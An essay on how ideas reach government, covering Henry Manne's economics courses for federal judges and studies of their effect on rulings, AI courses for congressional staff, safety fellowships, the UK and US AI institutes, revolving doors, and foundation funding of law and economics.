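Manne began by teaching economics to law professors. More than a thousand eventually completed his two-week courses, which started at the University of Rochester. In 1974 he helped found the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami, and a year later the center ran an institute for congressional staff. When he turned to judges in 1976, he did not know any, according to *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler, 1999). Henry Butler, who later directed the center under Manne, writes as a close friend but also says that he resigned in anger.

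Manne invited every federal judge with life tenure, offered to pay all expenses and promised places to whoever applied first. He opened the course to all of them because he expected critics to accuse him of recruiting judges whom his donors wanted to influence, and because he didn't want trial judges to think he preferred appellate ones. He hoped for twenty-five judges, and nineteen came to a resort on Key Largo, Florida, that November for two and a half weeks. Their teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, both Nobel laureates.

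Manne made the course long because he believed that two or three days of economics would do more harm than good, though he cut it to two weeks after the first year. He spread the teachers among the tables at meals so that they could steer the conversation. On one or two evenings, everyone met to air their doubts, including whether the course amounted to brainwashing. The course had more applicants than places from 1977 until the late 1980s.

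By 1991 the judges attended fourteen classes of three and a half hours each. Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, taught five of them, beginning with competition and demand. Other classes covered corporations, monopoly, property rights, statistics and foreign trade. Orley Ashenfelter of Princeton explained statistics by predicting the price of Bordeaux wine. Only the final class was about law and economics as such, and when judges asked how to use the material in court, Manne usually replied "that's your problem".

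Free trips to expensive resorts helped attract judges, but they could attend easier conferences in equally pleasant towns, and many wanted the material. Congress had passed a series of regulatory statutes in the early 1970s, and judges with no training in economics were deciding cases with large economic consequences. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who took two of Manne's courses, called the instruction "far more intense than the Florida sun". Robert Carter, a trial judge in New York and a self-described social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". He still came back for two more courses, because he had never before thought through what a social benefit costs.

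Manne also kept in touch with his graduates. He added an advanced course on statistics and financial data in 1978, one on antitrust in 1980, and others later. Of the 364 graduates still serving in 1998, 220 had also taken the statistics course.

### Who paid, and what the critics objected to

Business corporations and conservative foundations funded the center. Manne once wrote to eleven large corporations, stressing antitrust, and asked each for $10,000. Ten sent the money within a few weeks, and the eleventh a few weeks later.

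In January 1980 the *Washington Post* reported that the center had 105 corporate contributors, many of which regularly appeared before federal judges. The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* recounts that most of the judges the *Post* quoted said they hadn't known about the corporate money and that it wouldn't affect their decisions. In August 1980 the judiciary's ethics committee decided that a free course was a gift, which judges could accept if they disclosed it and the sponsor offered every applicant the same terms. It said judges should not attend if the sponsor was in litigation related to the course's subject.

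Manne promised to pay the judges' direct costs only from foundation money and to use corporate money for overhead and other programmes. The change did less than it seemed to, because each corporate dollar spent on overhead freed a foundation dollar for the judges. But Manne could now tell hesitant judges that the judiciary had looked into his course and allowed it, and demand kept growing.

Critics also thought the teaching was slanted. Manne maintained that he taught economics as a science, without the politics. Samuelson liked to open by saying he was there to provide ideological balance, and then lectured on finance and the benefits of free trade. George Priest, a Yale professor who often taught for Manne, later explained why this was a safe assignment: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." When judges pressed Samuelson to name what his colleagues had got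 wrong, he admitted that they disagreed about what government should do but agreed on how markets work.

The two were hard to keep apart in class. In 1979 *Fortune* quoted Alchian on an imaginary capsule that, if crushed, would clean all the air in Los Angeles. He said he would refuse to crush it because cleaner air would raise rents, and poor Black residents who were used to the smog would lose the discount they got for living with it. Most economists would accept the prediction about rents. But price theory cannot settle whether it is a reason to keep the smog, because that depends on how one weighs tenants against everyone else who breathes the air.

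Applications fell in the late 1980s. Butler suggests several causes, including working spouses and heavier criminal caseloads, but gives most weight to the spread of economics in law schools, to which Manne's courses for professors had contributed. The center, by then at George Mason University, shortened the course to ten days in 1998. Butler, by then dean of the law school, helped teach the Law & Economics Center's three-day *Short Course on Economics for Judges* (2019).

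### Measuring the effect on rulings

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) matched attendance records to the judges' decisions in about 200,000 federal appeals court cases between 1970 and 2005, and in about a million criminal sentences that trial judges imposed between 1992 and 2003. The appeals courts usually have the last word, since the Supreme Court reviews very few of their decisions. The article appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and the detailed results are in a long earlier manuscript (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024).

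Comparing judges who took the course with judges who didn't would be misleading, because judges who already liked economics were more likely to go. Ash and colleagues instead compared each judge with the same judge before the course. Courts in general were becoming more conservative, however, so they also subtracted the change among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Suppose a judge votes against a regulator in 40 percent of cases before the course and 60 percent afterwards, while those colleagues go from 45 to 50 percent. The estimated effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. In simplified form, the regression is

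Y = judge + court-and-year + γ × Post + error

Y is the decision. The first term is the judge's usual tendency, and the second is whatever was happening on that court in that year. Post equals 1 after the course and 0 before it, so γ is the effect of the course. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so graduates are unlikely to have received different kinds of cases.

The method would fail if judges signed up just as their views were changing for other reasons. First-come admission reduces this risk. While the course was oversubscribed, Manne moved late applicants to a later session, so luck partly determined the year a judge attended. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend, but among those who attended, party did not predict when they went, although older judges tended to go earlier.

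Ash and colleagues left out judges who never attended Manne's course. These judges used less economic language than future graduates did even before the graduates took the course, and they seem to have been catching up by other routes, such as law school and their clerks. They are therefore a poor guide to what graduates would have done without it. But leaving them out means the study cannot show how reluctant judges would have responded. The study also captures mainly short-run effects, because the judges used for comparison eventually took the course too.

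The researchers measured economic language with word embeddings, which place words close together if they tend to appear in similar contexts. They calculated how close each appeals opinion was to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". After judges took the course, their opinions moved closer to these terms by about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much opinions ordinarily differ). The shift was nearly half a standard deviation before 1987, when the ideas were still unfamiliar in most courts.

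Judges adopted the concepts of economics but not its statistical methods. Their use of statistical language did not increase and may have fallen, even though Ginsburg had thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

After attending Manne's course, appeals judges also voted against federal labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency about 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The course barely covered criminal law, but economists often analyse punishment as a deterrent, and some judges may have concluded on their own that harsher sentences would reduce crime.

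The rise was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but smaller and statistically uncertain for drug offences. Ash and colleagues link the difference to Friedman, who argued in his lectures for legalising drugs. This link is doubtful because Friedman stopped teaching after a few years and the sentencing data begin in 1992.

### The 9 percent persuasion rate

Researchers who study advertising and news often report a persuasion rate. It is the share of people who changed their behaviour, out of those who received a message and were not already doing what it urged. Ash and colleagues calculated one for the course:

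p = 100 × (Δy / Δe) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

They applied it to a separate sample, about 5 percent of appeals cases, in which coders had labelled each vote liberal or conservative. Before the course, future graduates voted conservatively in 46 percent of cases on labour and regulation, so y₀ is 0.46. Everyone who attended received the message, so the change in exposure, Δe, is 1. For the change in conservative voting, Δy, they used their lowest estimate, 0.05. The result is 100 × 0.05 / 0.54, or about 9 percent, which means that roughly one in eleven votes that would not have been conservative became conservative. Similar calculations give 11.6 percent for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting and 19.5 percent for the effect of a ten-week *Washington Post* subscription on Democratic voting.

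The figure is very uncertain. The underlying estimate of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with a persuasion rate anywhere from about −16 to 35 percent. The estimate for the years just after the course is higher, at 0.30, but it rests on only 800 votes. The suggestion that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism since the mid-1970s is also based on the 0.05 estimate. The Intercept, working from an early draft, had reported 28 to 42 percent.

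### How well the results hold up

Two choices by Ash and colleagues affect the main results a good deal. They gave each judge equal weight in each year, rather than weighting every case equally, and they left out judges who never attended.

| Outcome | Main short-run estimate | Every case counts equally | Never-attenders added, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic language (standard deviations) | +0.36 | +0.10, not significant | −0.06, not significant |
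| Votes against labour and environmental agencies (points) | +16 | −1, not significant | +10 |
| Any prison sentence (points) | +6 | +7 | +4 |

The effect on agency votes disappears when every case counts equally. This may be partly because the course mattered most in its early years, when courts heard fewer cases. A more serious problem is that graduates' votes on these agencies were already shifting relative to their colleagues' in the three years before they attended. Allowing each judge a separate trend removes that earlier shift, and the effect of the course remains. But Ash and colleagues concede that some judges may have chosen to attend because they were already becoming more conservative.

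The language effect fades over a judge's career. The prison result is the steadiest of the three and so the firmest evidence of Manne's influence, which is odd because he barely taught that subject. Even this result does not pass a stricter test for trends that began before the course.

The evidence is thinnest on antitrust, the subject Manne had stressed to his donors. The short-run analysis rests on about a hundred cases, and the estimates change sign with small changes in method. Ash and colleagues still listed laxer antitrust enforcement among their findings in a 2022 working paper, but they dropped it from the later abstract. The early draft had also reported that graduates influenced colleagues who hadn't attended, but Ash and colleagues later found little sign of this.

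Even a temporary influence on judges can have a lasting effect on the law, because later courts follow those judges' opinions. Between 1976 and 2005, graduates wrote the lead opinion in 28,720 appeals cases, and later appeals decisions cited those opinions more than 300,000 times. Two graduates, Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, reached the Supreme Court.

### AI courses for public officials

The nearest equivalent for AI is a summer course for congressional staff at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) reports that 24 staff members attended in 2022, the course's first year, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. Republicans and Democrats attended in equal numbers that year. Other universities have held shorter sessions. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024)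 reports that experts from Johns Hopkins met about 50 congressional staff in Washington in July 2024, and that Princeton had recently taught staff from Congress and federal agencies.

Agency staff and judges can also learn about AI from official sources. The AI Training Act of 2022 requires training for federal employees who buy AI systems, and the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' education agency, published an introduction to AI for judges in 2023.

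Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme for August 2026, includes biographies of 24 congressional staff members. Several were in a position to shape AI law. An aide to Representative Jay Obernolte was working on bills for a national AI framework, including federal preemption of state laws. A lawyer for Senator Josh Hawley was especially interested in AI alignment and control. Others handled appropriations, health or energy, where AI is one topic among many.

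Manne taught judges a single theory for about fifty hours. The staff members Stanford taught got about fifteen hours of classes, divided among topics including data, chips, robotics, medicine, schools and electricity. One hour went to safe and robust AI and another to governance. That is too little time for anyone to learn to assess a dangerous-capability evaluation, but a staff member could learn that such tests exist and whom to call about them, which is useful when drafting a bill at short notice.

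It is harder to say whether the course changes any laws. VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI* (2023) reported a 40 percent rise in applications for 2023, but application and attendance figures only measure interest. A study like the one of Manne's judges would be difficult to repeat, because judges sign their opinions and serve for decades, while congressional staff work anonymously for the members who vote and change jobs often. Stanford also selects among applicants to get a varied group, so those it admits differ from those it turns away. If it chose randomly among suitable applicants, a researcher could later compare those admitted with those turned away, for instance by asking both groups to find the flaws in a draft bill.

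### Companies, universities and safety groups as teachers

Companies know their own models better than any outsider, and can show officials systems that nobody else has seen. They also have the most to gain from how officials understand the subject. Nvidia, for example, sells most of the specialised chips used to train frontier models, so a law that discouraged large training runs could reduce its sales. An official who learned about compute thresholds only from Nvidia would likely hear more about their drawbacks than their benefits.

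A university can offer a wider range of views and has an academic reputation to protect, but it is not entirely separate from industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke on a panel about American-led innovation at the main dinner of the 2026 Stanford course, and the 2025 speakers included OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. Stanford HAI advertises "leaders from Silicon Valley" alongside its own scholars and people from civil society. Like Manne's judges, staff must disclose these trips when a private sponsor pays for them. The public can then find out who paid, but not why the organizers gave some topics more time or prominence than others.

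Safety groups would probably spend more time on severe risks, which a general course can only touch on. But they would find it harder to win officials' trust. An official who knows that a group wants stricter laws will discount what its teachers say, just as the judges arrived at Key Largo suspicious of Manne. Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded judges partly because its teachers were academics who had to report what their analysis showed, even when it was inconvenient. A safety group could gain similar credibility by inviting people who dispute its claims. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute would be a good choice, because they take the risk of scheming seriously but criticise the evidence for it.

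### Teaching a subject that experts dispute

Manne's teachers disagreed about government, but they shared a body of price theory that Samuelson could not fault. Nobody teaching AI safety has that advantage. AI researchers disagree about the facts themselves, including how likely advanced systems are to deceive their developers and whether present experiments provide much evidence about it. They have no agreed textbook to teach from in a two-week course, let alone a three-day one.

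Manne's experience suggests that teaching a single view as though it were settled can work for a while. Judges picked up the vocabulary quickly, and some apparently extended it to criminal sentencing, where nobody had taught them to use it. But they did not learn to check the claims behind it. Officials who learned the word "scheming" in the same way might see scheming in every strange output, or dismiss the whole idea once a critic discredited a famous example.

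What officials learn can also go out of date. Suresh Naidu, who co-wrote the study, told The Intercept that economics had moved on while the judges' version of it "got fossilized". In antitrust that took decades, but a staff member who attended Stanford's course in 2023 learned about models far weaker than those of 2026, and may have drafted definitions to fit them.

Giving equal time to every side is safer but can leave officials thinking that nobody knows anything, which favours doing nothing. A short course could instead concentrate on questions that officials can put to any expert, such as who ran a test, whether it had a control group, and what result would have changed the expert's mind. Researchers who disagree about the danger can mostly agree that these questions are fair. The experience of Manne's judges suggests that the habit of asking them is harder to teach than vocabulary,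 so a course would need exercises with real evaluations, and probably more than three days.

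## Placing people in government

Courses can teach officials to ask better questions, but whoever holds the post decides how to act on the answers. Without a new statute, the head of an enforcement agency can choose which cases to bring or drop, hire deputies, issue guidelines and decide what the government will argue in other people's lawsuits. Junior staff have a less visible influence because they write the first drafts of memos, hearing questions and bills, and a busy superior may change very little. They also learn how the institution works, and some of them come back years later to run it.

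People who make appointments can seldom judge a candidate's ideas directly. Unusual ideas make the choice even riskier, because the person who made the appointment takes the blame if the candidate turns out to be a crank. They therefore look for a record they can read, or for someone they already trust who will vouch for the candidate.

### The 1981 appointments

William Baxter, Reagan's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, showed how much one official can do with existing law. On 8 January 1982 he announced that he was dropping the government's thirteen-year-old case against IBM and settling its case against AT&T on terms that would break up the telephone company. Baxter based both decisions on the same theory. He thought competition would discipline a company like IBM, whereas a company with a regulated monopoly over local telephone lines could use that monopoly to hinder rivals in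 long-distance calls and equipment.

Congress could still stop Baxter. In 1983 his division asked the Supreme Court to relax a rule that flatly banned manufacturers from setting the prices shops charged. In response, Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to make that argument, and the rule stood until 2007.

Baxter left after less than three years, but judges stay much longer. Reagan appointed Richard Posner, who served until 2017, to the federal appeals court in Chicago in 1981, and Robert Bork to the one in Washington a few months later. Frank Easterbrook, another Chicago professor, joined Posner's court in 1985. In 1989 Easterbrook rejected a claim that an egg producer had sold below cost to ruin its rivals, reasoning that the market was so open that the producer could never have recovered its losses afterwards. Four years later the Supreme Court adopted the requirement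 that plaintiffs show such losses could be recovered, which Lina Khan attacked in her article on Amazon. In 1996 Posner had to follow an old precedent that barred suppliers from capping retail prices, but he wrote that it had "wobbly, moth-eaten foundations". The Supreme Court quoted the phrase when it unanimously overturned the precedent a year later.

All four men were professors with long lists of publications, so Reagan's advisers could tell from their writing what they were likely to do. Opponents could read the same work, and they went through Bork's when Reagan nominated him to the Supreme Court in 1987. The Senate rejected him 58 to 42.

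### The Federalist Society

Bork's defeat gave later presidents a reason to prefer candidates who had published less, but they then needed other people to tell them what those candidates believed. The Federalist Society was well placed to do this because it had grown into a national network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Law students at Yale and Chicago had founded it in 1982, with Bork and Antonin Scalia among their faculty advisers.

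The society takes no official positions on law or policy, files no briefs and endorses no nominees. It mostly holds debates, often with a liberal on the other side. Its members disagree about whether judges should strike down economic regulation or defer to legislatures, and an official position would have driven one group away. *Lawyers and the Conservative Counterrevolution* (2018), a review of two books on the movement, treats managing such tensions as a continuing challenge for conservative lawyers. Having no official positions also meant that students could join without endorsing a platform.

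Debates also let older lawyers watch younger ones argue, sometimes over many years, before recommending them for a clerkship or a government job. Members lost a little social standing at law schools where most people were liberal, so joining was a fairly reliable sign of commitment. By 1989, Lee Liberman, one of the Chicago founders, was working in the White House counsel's office, where she helped choose judges.

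Critics say the society is neutral in name only. Leonard Leo, its longtime executive vice-president, helped Donald Trump draw up lists of Supreme Court candidates in 2016. The society replies that people like Leo advise politicians in a personal capacity. A network also cannot guarantee that the people it recommends will follow orders. In May 2025, after a trade court ruled against his tariffs, Trump complained that the society had given him "bad advice" about judges.

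*What Consequences Do Ideas Have?* (Tushnet 2008), a review of Steven Teles's book, ranks law and economics in the universities as the least important of the three parts of the conservative legal movement that Teles described, behind the Federalist Society and the conservative public interest law firms. That ranking seems right for constitutional law. In antitrust, however, Baxter, Posner and Bork owed their posts to scholarship, since the Federalist Society barely existed when Reagan chose them.

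### The 2021 appointments and the staff beneath them

Khan rose through junior posts. In 2018 she was a legal fellow in the office of Rohit Chopra, a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). She then joined the staff of a House subcommittee investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, and helped write its report. By 2021 people in both Congress and the FTC could vouch for her work. The Senate confirmed her to the commission in June by 69 votes to 28, and Biden made her chair the same day, when she was 32. Tim Wu had joined the National Economic Council in March, and Jonathan Kanter took over the Justice Department's antitrust division in November.

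*Biden's Antitrust Revolutionaries*, published that summer in Project Syndicate by Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago and Richard Posner's son, described a contest between this movement and the "traditional technocrats" of antitrust. Many of the technocrats now worked for Khan. The FTC had about 1,100 employees, nearly all career staff who would outlast her, and a chair can bring in only a few dozen people. Most of the agency's lawyers and economists had built their careers on cases about prices and output. The neo-Brandeisians had few experienced litigators of their own because their ideas had not been taught for decades, as law and economics had been before Baxter. Khan chose Holly Vedova, who had spent most of her career at the agency, to run the competition bureau. Khan also needed three votes out of five to act, and she lost her majority for seven months when Chopra left in October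 2021.

Morale fell sharply. In the annual federal employee survey, the share of FTC respondents who had a high level of respect for the agency's senior leaders dropped from 83 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2021. Bloomberg Law counted 71 senior lawyers who left in 2021 and 2022, more than in any other two years since 2000. Khan's critics blamed her management, including an early ban on staff speaking at public events. But law firms were also raising pay steeply in those years, and people were quitting jobs across the economy. The turnover figures don't show how much each cause contributed. The survey is stronger evidence for the critics' view, because the question was about leadership and the fall came within a single year, although scores later partly recovered.

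Khan had a harder job than Reagan's appointees in one respect, because bringing a case takes a team of willing lawyers and economists several years, while a single official can sign off on dropping it. The FTC's staff shrank from about 1,700 in 1980 to fewer than 1,000 by the end of the decade, which suited leaders who wanted to do less. A movement that wants more enforcement needs willing staff as well as leaders. AI safety advocates have the same need, since most of what they want from government involves testing models, reading companies' reports and investigating incidents.

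### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

So far the AI safety community has placed people mostly in junior posts. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, recruits people who know about AI or biotechnology, teaches them how Washington works and helps them find a temporary place in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank. The host interviews and chooses the candidate and directs the work, and Horizon pays. Horizon follows an older model. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has sent technologists since 2016. The model appeals to congressional offices because they have small budgets and few staff who could read a technical paper on AI.

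Horizon vouches for its fellows much as the Federalist Society vouches for lawyers, but unlike the society, it also pays the salaries of people working in government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, some of them in offices that were drafting AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew attention towards extinction and bioweapons and away from harms such as biased decisions. They also suspected that the rules Horizon's donors favoured, such as licences for powerful models, would protect the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

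Horizon replied that it selects fellows independently of its donors and does not tell them what to think, and Open Philanthropy said it had no part in placing them. Both statements can be true without answering the criticism, because a donor doesn't have to instruct anyone if the programme attracts people who already share the donor's worries. An office that would otherwise have had no AI specialist then gets one who thinks severe risks are the most important part of the subject. But Politico reported on money and placements, and did not identify a provision that a fellow had put into law. Members of Congress could also ignore their fellows, or hire others. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a group of AI fellows in Congress through the AAAS.

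The public can find out a fair amount about these arrangements. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, and Horizon names its fellows and its main funders. Senate rules require offices to report staff who are paid by someone else, and who pays them. The criminal conflict-of-interest law covers staff whom non-profits lend to federal agencies, but it deals with financial interests, such as shares or a future job. A donor who wants a policy but would earn nothing from it falls outside the usual definition.

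Industry figures have since extended the charge from fellows to senior officials. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He had earlier pointed out that several of Biden's AI officials went on to work there. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported much of the administration's AI policy and that SB 53, the California law it had backed, exempts smaller developers. His reply is reasonable about the law but does not address the hiring.

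### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government went further than fellowships and hired the researchers itself. In November 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described a wide range of dangers, including disruption of labour markets and the concentration of "unaccountable power into the hands of a few".

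In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed to a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own.

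The institute's research narrowed less than its name suggests. Five months later, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the institute published their critique of scheming research, and the institute has also run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. In November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister about companies using AI to build their next models, a subject also missing from Kyle's list.

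The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It organises itself more like a start-up than a government department. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there, according to the institute's *Our fourth progress report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with attracting top technical people to government for less than companies pay, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

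The institute lacks legal power. It can find a problem and tell the company and ministers, but it cannot make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access is under threat. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, adds that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when it disagrees with the government's assessment of a model.

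On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute's directors were very uncertain, but thought AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham then set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said the intervention had come from the institute, from talks with other leaders and from AI companies that had themselves become worried. This is probably the clearest case of technical staff changing a government's stated position on AI, although the principles are not yet binding.

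Parliament has found the institute less responsive. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to its director that the institute had not confirmed a meeting requested in July until September, when it proposed a date on which members would be away.

### The American centre

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2024 the institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher highly regarded among alignment researchers, to lead its work on safety. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment. They reportedly feared that Christiano's links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among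 the gravest dangers, would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, serve as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. In 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

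The leadership changed even more often. Collin Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, became director in April 2026 and held the post for less than a week (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reported that this left federal oversight of AI without a permanent head. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

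By November the centre still had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

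A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen at once. The centre has a role in the administration's plans for testing models before release, so its findings may matter more than before, but outsiders have no published reports to check them against.

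The British institute has kept its technical staff through a change of governing party and three prime ministers. Its American counterpart, CAISI, began with a similar purpose and employed at least one researcher of comparable standing, but a few political decisions unsettled it. FTC commissioners have fixed terms and an agency that Congress created in 1914, while the head of CAISI has no such protection.

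### Moving between companies, evaluators and government

Government testers need to know how frontier models are built and how they fail, and most people who know this learned it at the companies. A tester who has trained large models can tell whether a company's evaluation was thorough or missed a dangerous skill that a better prompt would have revealed. Company staff are also more likely to respond to a former colleague, which matters to an institute that depends on companies' goodwill.

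Those links can also make it harder to be strict. Transformer describes several of them around METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations linked to effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded before joining the government, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. People in the field told Transformer that colleagues generally handle these ties in good faith. But a company that disliked a test result could cite the ties to discredit it, as could a critic who thought the result too lenient.

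People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser to the same company. The official assessment of his job, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of it, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decisions he had made specific to Anthropic. That test is narrow, because an official can favour an industry for years without deciding anything about one company, or can avoid antagonising future employers.

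In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds AI research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious for Clifford to manage by stepping out of particular decisions.

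Antitrust officials face a similar dispute, usually over their opinions. In 2021 Amazon and Facebook demanded that Khan stay out of cases about them because she had already criticised them in print. A federal judge rejected Facebook's argument the following January. Appointees normally have views about an industry, and are often chosen for them. Owning shares in a company or negotiating for a job there is different, and governments can deal with it by requiring officials to sell the shares and wait before changing sides. Long waiting periods are a drawback in AI, because knowledge dates quickly and a researcher who expects to be unemployable for two years may never join the government.

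Publishing test methods and results would be less burdensome, because outsiders could then judge the work without trusting the tester. But independent people would still be in short supply. Burnham's third principle calls for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced one of the appointments behind Burnham's new AI policy, a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Leung worked at OpenAI before joining the institute.

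## Who pays for the work, and what dependence does to it

People who check developers' work need salaries, and so do the professors, teachers and fellows who bring an idea to the government's attention. Few customers will buy such work, because its benefits go to the public, so the money has to come from foundations, wealthy individuals, governments or the companies that a new rule would affect.

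Each source can distort the work it pays for. If one foundation pays for most of a field, researchers may drift towards questions that its staff find interesting. People may avoid criticising whoever pays them. Researchers who need a company's models or data may pick projects that the company is willing to help with. How much this happens depends on the amount of money, how long it lasts, and how easily the donor can take it back.

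### The Olin Foundation

John M. Olin, who ran a chemicals and ammunition business, set up his foundation in 1953. It gave away more than $370 million before closing in 2005, according to WordDisk's *John M. Olin fellow*. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*, an admiring account from an association of donors, puts the foundation's spending on law and economics at more than $68 million. That averages less than $3 million a year. About $50 million of the total went to programmes within law schools, according to the same association's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus*, and most of the rest paid for individual research and special projects.

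The foundation gave Henry Manne's Miami center an early grant of $100,000 in 1974, as Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics* recounts. The foundation later concentrated on the most prestigious law schools, including Chicago, Harvard, Yale and Stanford. Its staff expected less prominent schools to feel they had to teach whatever the leading ones taught. The leading schools also produce a disproportionate share of federal judges.

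Olin's staff had another reason to choose economics. James Piereson, who ran the foundation, said that a dean would turn down money for conservative constitutional law but would consider law and economics, because it had academic content. He still believed that the subject favoured free markets and limited government. "It seems neutral but isn't in fact," he said, as quoted in *UnKoch Our Courts* (2019), a report by UnKoch My Campus, which campaigns against donors' influence on universities.

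The Olin Foundation supported law and economics over many years. In the mid-1980s it gave Harvard $900,000, which turned existing courses and seminars into a formal programme with student fellowships and prizes (*New Program Ties Ec and Law*, The Harvard Crimson). In 2003 it gave the same programme $10 million, which Blenkinsopp's *Law School Gets $10 Million Gift* described as the largest foundation grant in the law school's history. Stanford received a final $3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift*. Olin had wanted the foundation to spend everything within a generation of his death, so that later managers could not turn his money to other purposes.

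Olin's staff had little control over the money once an elite school had received it. A former Olin Fellow at Yale, writing on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, recalled that Yale gave financial aid only according to need. The fellowships therefore replaced aid those students would have received anyway, and freed Yale's own money for other things. Olin's staff were nonetheless delighted in 2000 that 61 former fellows had become law professors. The blogger thought most of them would have succeeded anyway, but acknowledged that the scholarships may have persuaded sceptical professors to tolerate a more useful programme of faculty research.

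George Mason University's law school accepted much tighter conditions in 2016, when the Charles Koch Foundation and an anonymous donor promised it $30 million. According to UnKoch My Campus, the donors could review the school's operations every year and withdraw the money at any time. The gift also depended on Henry Butler remaining dean.

### Corporate gifts and the drift to the centre

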